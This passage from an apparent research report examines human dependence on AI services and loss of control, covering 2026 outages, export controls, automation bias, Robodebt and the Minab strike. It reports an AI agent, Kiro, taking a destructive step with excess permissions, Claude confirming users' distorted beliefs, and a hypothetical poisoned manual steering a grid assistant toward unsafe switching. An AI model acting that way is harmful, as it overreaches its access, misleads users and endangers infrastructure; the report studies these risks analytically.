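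Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning the next day, 19 days after the order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had added a filter to the returning service that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

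The loss of Fable 5 was a mild test of dependence. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been available for only three days. Few organisations could have dismissed staff or abandoned an older system in that time. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working, and in Anthropic's own tests several of them found the same software vulnerabilities that had prompted the order. The documented harm was disruption and lost access, for which Anthropic apologised.

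The episode shows that a government can sever a dependency on a private supplier. One department stopped a commercial service worldwide in one evening, on evidence that the supplier disputed. Customers in other countries had no say in the decision and no practical way to delay it. Running a model with openly available weights on their own machines would protect them against a wider order, but using several American suppliers would not, because the same government could restrict all of them at once.

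### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

Users had plenty of alternatives after the Fable 5 withdrawal, but on the morning of 3 September three of the most popular, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, failed together. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three services to fail at once. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, which both drew on the companies' status pages.

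| Service | Start | End | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | About 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
| Gemini | User reports only | Unknown | None; Google did not confirm an incident |

For the first 80 minutes, people who relied on Claude for programming could switch to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but for about the next half hour they might have found both unavailable. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that businesses increasingly use several AI providers as a fallback, which does little good when several fail together. However, the failures were partial, disrupting access for some users according to Xinhua, so many requests presumably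 still succeeded.

The Claude and Grok outages may have shared a cause, since the two services failed within about seven minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Anthropic may have been one of them. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis.

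That suggests a common failure, but there may not have been one. Anthropic did not name an outside supplier when it described its problem, and it also rents infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that it is unclear which partners the outage affected. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so a common failure would have to involve something both sets share, such as electricity, cooling or a network connection.

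ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the others because it began more than an hour later and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error. Some users on X suggested that people who could no longer use Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This would be a cascade of load, like those in the sandpile models. Nobody has shown that it happened on 3 September, though OpenAI's earlier outages show that the mechanism is realistic. OpenAI (2026) reported that a faulty configuration change on 3 February had caused errors, and that repeated attempts to connect then put extra load on other systems and slowed recovery in one region. A week later, demand exceeded the capacity available for one of its models. OpenAI restored normal service after about 105 minutes, partly by shedding load, as grid operators do (OpenAI, 2026).

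CircleID reports that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had announced no major incident at the time. The overlap could therefore have been a coincidence or involved a component that does not appear on public status pages.

SpaceX could also interrupt Claude's service by ending its lease of computing capacity to Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Musk has said that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power becomes scarce. Claude's users depend on Anthropic, which in turn depends on a supplier that also develops a competing model.

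### How much protection several suppliers give

A shared component matters even more with three suppliers than with the two in the earlier triage example. Suppose three AI providers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the share of time during which all three are down is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one part in a million. That is about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that all three rely on one component, such as a data centre, which fails 0.5% of the time and takes all of them down with it. The rest of each provider's downtime comes from its own faults. All three are now down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, which is 5,000 times as long.

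Each provider is available 99% of the time in both cases, so a hospital could not tell the cases apart by comparing the three companies' reliability figures. Adding a fourth provider that used the same component would hardly help. If the hospital instead had a fallback that did not need the component and that also failed 1% of the time, independently, it would be without any service for only about 26 minutes a year.

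According to Notebookcheck's figures, ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and claude.ai 0.6%. If the two fail independently, they should be down together for roughly 2.8 minutes in 90 days. On 3 September their problems overlapped for about 34 minutes, roughly as much as independent failures would produce in three years.

Overlapping outages on one morning are weak evidence that the services share a component. Outages last for hours, so even independent ones will go years without overlapping and then overlap for a long time. Services with no physical connection can also fail at the same time because, for example, engineers make changes during working hours, when demand is also highest.

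Some shared components are well documented. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, that disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Among the developer disruptions with a known cause in Wu's registry, 27% came from problems at a cloud supplier, 20% from changes to software or settings, 19% from excess demand, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing. But 95% of the companies' status reports do not give a cause, so the true shares could be quite different. A customer would find it hard to tell from public information which suppliers have independent weaknesses.

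### What outages reveal about trading

Financial markets record every trade, so researchers can check whether activity changes when an AI service stops. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied the US stock market during ChatGPT outages. They found eight large outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, Chong reports that trading volume fell by about 10% of its average level.

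Trading began to fall about 30 minutes into an outage. Investors were more likely using ChatGPT to read and interpret information than to place orders, because trading would otherwise have dropped at once. The drop was also larger for companies that had just published news. Cheng and colleagues found larger declines among professional investors than among private ones.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) divided trading days into five-minute intervals and found that during ChatGPT outages, private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower and they made 6.3% fewer trades. A placebo test showed no significant effect.

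These studies show that people changed their behavior when ChatGPT stopped. It is less clear that they lost anything important, since an investor who waits two hours to buy a share may be no worse off. Prices also moved less during the outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. The market kept working, but the drop in informed trading matters if it makes prices less accurate.

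Wu's study separates people who use AI to build a system from systems that use AI while running. It covers automated traders on Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run small programs called contracts. Some traders write contracts that profit from price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records the release of each new contract and the trades it makes, so Wu could observe the two separately.

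Let *Y* be the number of traders' addresses that release a new trading contract on a given day, and let *H*₀, *H*₁, *H*₂ and *H*₃ be the hours of disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on that day and on each of the three days before. Wu's model is

expected *Y* = exp(*a* + *b*₀*H*₀ + *b*₁*H*₁ + *b*₂*H*₂ + *b*₃*H*₃ + weekday effect + month effect).

Wu estimates that an eight-hour outage reduces the expected number of contracts released that day by 33%, or about 5% for each hour of disruption, compounded. Releases were 18% below usual one day later, 34% below after two days and 23% above after three. Wu suggests that an outage delays both contracts in final testing and contracts at an earlier stage, which then appear together on the third day, but that day's increase is not statistically significant. Over the four days, traders released about 15% fewer contracts than usual, with an uncertainty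 range from 31% fewer to almost no change.

Outages hardly affected contracts that were already running. During outages at any of the 17 AI companies, the number of trades that profited from price differences was 0.99 times its usual level, with a range of 0.96 to 1.02. This makes sense because such a contract has to act within milliseconds, whereas a request to a large language model takes several seconds. The number of liquidations did fall during outages. In a liquidation, a trader repays part of a loan that its collateral no longer safely covers, and receives collateral at a discount. Wu treats the fall as unexplained because its timing did not match the outages well and liquidations depend heavily on sudden price movements.

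This evidence has weaknesses. The blockchain does not show who uses AI, so Wu infers it from the timing. On Base, a second blockchain, new contracts that traders signed directly fell to 76% of their usual number during OpenAI outages. But hourly releases of trading contracts there did not fall when Wu looked at all the AI companies together. Wu compared many outcomes, groups and time lags, so some of the declines could be due to chance.

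If the main result is right, software that people write with AI can keep working when the AI service is interrupted. A hospital whose rota program was written with a coding assistant could still produce tomorrow's rota during an outage. But it might lose the ability to repair or change the program, and that loss would grow as the outage continued.

### What outages reveal about work

The longest test of ordinary work without a major AI service took place in Italy. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and people in Italy lost normal access to it for four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the effect using data on 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they found no overall change in experienced developers' productivity, though simple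 tasks such as fixing bugs became slightly slower.

*Beyond Code* (2025) objects that research on the ban compared only the four days before it with the four days after. That is long enough to show the initial inconvenience, but not how people adapt or what they forget. People could also still reach ChatGPT through a VPN. And ChatGPT was only four months old, so most programmers had learned to work without it.

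Investors seem to have expected more harm than the programmers experienced. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies suffered most. Financial analysts in Italy also published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, which is more direct evidence that the ban affected work. The share prices are harder to interpret because they reflect investors' fears about future regulation as well as any work lost in April 2023.

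Oh and colleagues studied how people cope without large language models. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without the models for four days and record each moment when they wanted to use one. The participants then gave interviews of about an hour.

Many tasks took longer than the participants expected. Some participants worked overtime, accepted lower standards or postponed tasks until the study ended. One student stopped polishing emails written in English. Several disliked asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, although two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the software. Participants also reported some benefits, including a clearer understanding of their work and a stronger feeling that it was their own.

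Four days without AI did not stop anyone from working, but the study may understate the difficulty. One student said they would not have taken part if a programming assignment had been due, because they had never done one without ChatGPT. Participants also knew when the study would end, so it made sense to postpone tasks that would pile up during a longer withdrawal with no end date.

People who use AI can also get better at working without it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working faster when it was unavailable, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. A worker may end up like these agents, rather than like the student, if the AI system shows them how to do a task instead of simply doing it.

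All these interruptions were short, and most people affected could turn to another AI model, a search engine, a colleague or their own earlier habits. The results therefore show only how people manage while they wait for a service to return, not what would happen if it never returned or if the substitutes had disappeared first.

### AI inside physical systems and infrastructure

Interrupting an AI system that helps run transport or electricity can cause more trouble than interrupting a chatbot, because it can affect people who have never used the system. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure. It concludes that operators in energy, water, communications, transport, healthcare and finance are increasingly using this AI, and are adopting it faster than they are developing ways to check that it is safe.

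Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical power company whose AI assistant reads manuals, fault reports and notes about the grid, and then helps staff diagnose problems. If an attacker altered one of those documents, the assistant might recommend an unsafe switching operation, and a tired operator might accept it. Their review synthesizes published work on how such risks arise. It is good evidence that AI has entered these industries, as Pendleton and colleagues also concluded for the United States, but it does not measure how many essential services would stop without AI. A company depends much less on an AI that advises an engineer who can also consult a paper manual than on one that controls a switch.

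Operators may not know how dependent they are on AI. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that staff use without formal approval, perhaps to diagnose a fault or write a short program. Nobody plans a fallback for a tool that is not on the organisation's records. They also warn that organisations that seem independent can share models, software libraries and cloud suppliers, so that one compromised component exposes all of them. This is the shared-component problem again, made harder because the component might keep running and give bad advice.

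On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation caused a large power cut in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked the road. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came too slowly.

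Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. Passengers could walk or use other transport, and the main documented harm was worse congestion on already disrupted streets. The human backup failed, not the cars' own software. It could handle occasional requests from individual cars but not simultaneous requests from much of the fleet. An organisation that tests its fallback on one department at a time could miss the same weakness.

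Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should leave fewer cars stalled, but it also delegates more to the cars, since people confirm fewer of their decisions.

The 13-hour Amazon Web Services outage linked to the Kiro agent, also in December 2025, was probably much smaller than the regional failure that Chin and colleagues describe. The *Financial Times* reported the agent's role in February 2026. Amazon replied that the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said that computing, storage and databases had kept working, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem.

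Amazon also blamed the incident on an employee's incorrectly configured access permissions instead of on AI. The two explanations are compatible, since the agent could have taken the destructive step because a person had given it too much access. Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, but it is also best placed to know which services stopped. It says customers temporarily lost a view of their bills. The case is therefore useful evidence about the danger of giving an AI agent broad permissions, but it does little to show that society depends on such agents.

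### AI systems that are hard to remove

Lock-in differs from these cases because people want to stop using a service that still works, rather than keep one that has stopped. The US Department of Defense has tried to stop using Claude. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist.

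President Trump announced the break on 27 February 2026 but gave the department six months to phase out Anthropic's products. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly still part of the Maven system that the military used to find targets. In March, CBS News reported on an internal memo that set a 180-day deadline and allowed exemptions for critical work if there was no viable alternative.

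The department had the formal authority to stop using Claude, strongly wanted to do so, and had other companies willing to replace it. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks within hours of the break. Even so, the department expected removal to take months. Anthropic had been able to disable Fable 5 in one evening, but that model was three days old and its users had had little time to build around it. The difference fits the idea that stopping becomes harder as people connect more of their work to a system. It does not show that stopping ever becomes prohibitively hard, and six months is a modest delay by the standards of military procurement.

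The legal dispute continued after the phase-out period. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In effect, the government objected to depending on a supplier that could change what the military's software would do. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

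A model that a company runs on its own machines avoids this problem but can still be hard to remove. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned about American companies' use of Chinese models with openly available weights. As The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. They argued that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring their use in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

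The estimate that removal would take years comes from politicians who want restrictions, and no company has tested it by removing such a model under orders. It is probably too pessimistic for a company that sends ordinary requests to a model and could send them to another instead. Removal would take longer for a company that had trained the model further on its own data, because it would have to repeat that training with a replacement and then check that every product built on the model still worked.

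## Studies of people making decisions through AI systems

People can also lose control while using an AI service that works normally and that they could cancel at any time. If an AI system selects the information, proposes the action and carries it out, the person who approves each step keeps formal authority but may have little influence over the result. Many AI safeguards rely on a human to make the final decision, so it matters how often that person can catch a mistake.

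Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use a method from safety engineering to trace where control fails. Whoever is in charge makes decisions using a process model, a picture of the situation that can be wrong or out of date. At the imaginary hospital, even a careful director will send nurses to the wrong ward if the triage dashboard is an hour behind. Barrett and colleagues also describe a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for example by signing without reading.

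### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on the two kinds of error it produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a nurse sends home a patient who is having a heart attack because the triage software rated the case as minor. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

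Psychologists studied automation bias long before large language models existed. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained the bias mainly by how people divide their attention. A pilot or nurse with five things to watch gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. Because this is often sensible, the bias is hard to train away.

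Researchers usually measure automation bias by asking people to make a decision, showing them an AI's advice, and counting how many switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a version of this method to compare people at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The method captures only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the AI didn't alert them, are harder to study because there is no advice to accept or reject.

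A reviewer who overrides the AI more often is not always a better safeguard. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors but also rejects a share *f* of the correct advice. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, and rejecting correct advice to a wrong one, the share of wrong final decisions is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

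Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the AI's correct answers. The final error rate is then about 3%. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 4% of the correct answers instead, the final error rate is 5.8%, which is worse than the AI alone. A person can also accept nearly all of an AI's advice and still be in control. A nurse who accepts the 95% of suggestions that are right and corrects the rest has complete control over the outcome.

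### Experiments with wrong advice

Training in the use of AI does not reliably protect people from its mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such output. Half saw only correct suggestions, while the others saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. Both groups had AI advice, so the experiment does not show how the doctors would have done alone.

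Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with advice that they believed came from an AI system. When the advice was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

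Other experiments have found smaller effects. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also about pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task. These results weaken the common claim that people defer more to machines when hurried.

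The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. Staff would probably also correct fewer errors if a form let them accept AI advice with one click but required a written reason to reject it.

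According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, triage software might explain a low rating by citing a blood-pressure reading, which a nurse can take again in a minute. A fluent paragraph about general risk factors would give the nurse nothing to check. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

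These experiments may exaggerate the problem in real workplaces. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. Radiologists in a trial also know that a wrong answer won't harm a patient or put their licence at risk, as it could in a hospital.

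There is also good evidence of people overriding a faulty system in real use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided whether to investigate families that callers had reported. Software gave each family a risk score, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account as well as the score. But they overrode only some of the wrong scores, and the software made one recommendation at a time to people whose job was to consider each case.

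### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Many of the questions that people bring to AI, such as whether to leave a partner, have no correct answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to an adviser or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars does not count by itself.

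It is seldom clear from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They also counted conversations with signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Conversations with signs that it happened |
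|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each of the three kinds in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

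The risk depended strongly on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In typical cases, Claude told users that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages that they seemed to send unchanged. Users mostly asked for these judgments and messages. They also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so training a model on these ratings alone could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

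Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 conversations with signs of moderate or severe reliance on AI, and in about a quarter the user's other sources of support seemed to have collapsed. Message limits distressed some users. An outage like those of September 2026 could be much more serious for these people than for programmers who could switch tools.

A classifier of transcripts cannot follow a person from one conversation to the next, so it misses people who regret a decision later and never tell Claude. Its counts of actual harm are therefore probably too low. Classification errors could bias the other counts in either direction. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale it could still be rating mild cases as moderate. False alarms matter especially when real cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation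 in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% it found.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings. All the data come from one company's product, and the company's own model classified the conversations.

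Even a perfect classifier would not measure whether people could take their decisions back. Someone who copies a message from Claude can still write their own the next day. Sharma and colleagues accept that the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues is more permanent and structural, because it excludes people from the systems they would need to influence. The study by Sharma and colleagues is good evidence that some people let AI make judgements for them, but only weak evidence that they cannot go back to making those judgements themselves.

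### Robodebt

Hundreds of thousands of people in Australia lost control over part of their income through Robodebt, a much simpler system that the government ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared records from two agencies and did some arithmetic, without using AI in the modern sense. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

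Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their entitlement depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only annual totals. When the two records seemed to disagree and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing. They then appeared to owe money for benefits they had been fully entitled to.

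Before Robodebt, officials checked many such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. Robodebt removed most of this work and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. Recipients could still appeal, first within the department and then to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt.

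This appeal route protected some of the people who used it but did not correct the system. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and each applied only to the person who had appealed. The department did not appeal unfavourable rulings to the higher level, where decisions were public, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. Government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that this method might not be lawful.

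People regained control through the courts. Victoria Legal Aid helped recipients bring cases in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that a debt it had claimed from one of them, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. That month it stopped relying on averaging alone, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. The Commission heard from families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

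Officials could have switched Robodebt off at any time, so it was not a case of lock-in. The recipients lost control because the people who could stop the system did not want to, and regained it because a court independent of the department could require the department to justify its method. A more sophisticated system would be harder to challenge. Lawyers could explain the fault in Robodebt by pointing to a single step of arithmetic, but they could not explain a fault that way if the decision came from a language model and depended on thousands of details.

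### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media reports of 168 children and 14 adults killed. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

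The most detailed account comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what they said:

1. US databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings.
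2. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
3. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.
4. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they thought it would.
5. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch.

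Relying on Maven to flag old records would be an error of omission, because users took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different people. Better warnings would help prevent another such strike if users had never seen one, but would do little if officials had decided to ignore them.

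US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of review, because several teams could work at once and planners had probably reviewed many of the targets before the war. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace reduced the time for further confirmation. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that short review times make meaningful human control over targets increasingly difficult.

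Reviewers might have missed the error even with extra time. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a reviewer who looked outside the file could have found it without secret intelligence.

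#### What each party has said

The Pentagon has said publicly only that the incident remains under investigation. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Unnamed officials have disagreed about the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and attributed the incident to human error of a kind common in war. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said the causes included over-reliance on Maven, bad intelligence and old imagery. The later account draws on a more complete investigation, but neither group has published evidence.

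Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. A person familiar with its work said the company had since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these had already caught some anomalies. The features may reduce future errors of omission. They also give users more reason to expect Maven to find problems, so users may check less carefully themselves.

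Press reports conflict over the role of Anthropic's model Claude in choosing US military targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. According to an article by the Russian state outlet RT, republished by Iran Herald, Amodei said the use of AI in the strike had not violated the company's "red lines".

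In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a US war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Torpey reports that the mission found the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly. These findings hold people and a state responsible, whatever the software recommended.

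Egypt Independent reported that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Until it does, the public cannot check how long anyone spent reviewing the site, what Maven displayed, who ignored which warning, or whether Claude processed the record.

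The military might have made the same mistake without AI. The outdated record was older than the war. In 1988, a US warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people with no AI involved. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing tasks. AI probably made it easier to act quickly on a bad record, but nobody has shown that the strike depended on it.

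### When the final say gives control

A person who approves an AI system's decisions needs time to form their own view, and whether they have it depends partly on staffing. If a proper check takes ten minutes and 60 recommendations arrive every hour, checking them all takes ten people. An organisation with two people can check 12 of the 60 and approves the other 48 in name only.

The approver also needs information that does not come from the system. Hotline staff in Allegheny County had such information, but reviewers of the Minab site apparently did not. At the imaginary hospital, the director could call a ward and ask how long patients have been waiting. Studying the dashboard for longer would mostly make the director more confident in its wrong figures.

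Rejecting a recommendation is only practical if there is an alternative. If the rota software produces the only rota, a director who rejects it has no staff plan for the morning, and so will probably accept even a bad one. The alternative may be a second system or a person who can still do the work. Having such a person depends on whether people keep their skills when AI does most of the task.

Finally, someone must be able to reverse the decision and stop the system from repeating it. Australia's tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not make the department stop averaging incomes. A missile strike cannot be reversed, so decisions like it need to be checked beforehand, however much the checks slow them down.

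An institution that lacks one of these conditions can often restore it, but somebody has to notice the need first. A military can rebuild its civilian-harm teams, and a government can bring back the officials who used to telephone employers. Among the Claude users who had acted on distorted beliefs, however, most expressed continued belief rather than regret. People who do not know they have lost control have no reason to try to regain it, so a loss through intermediation could last a long time even when it would be easy to reverse.

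## Experiments and models on whether people can take work back from AI

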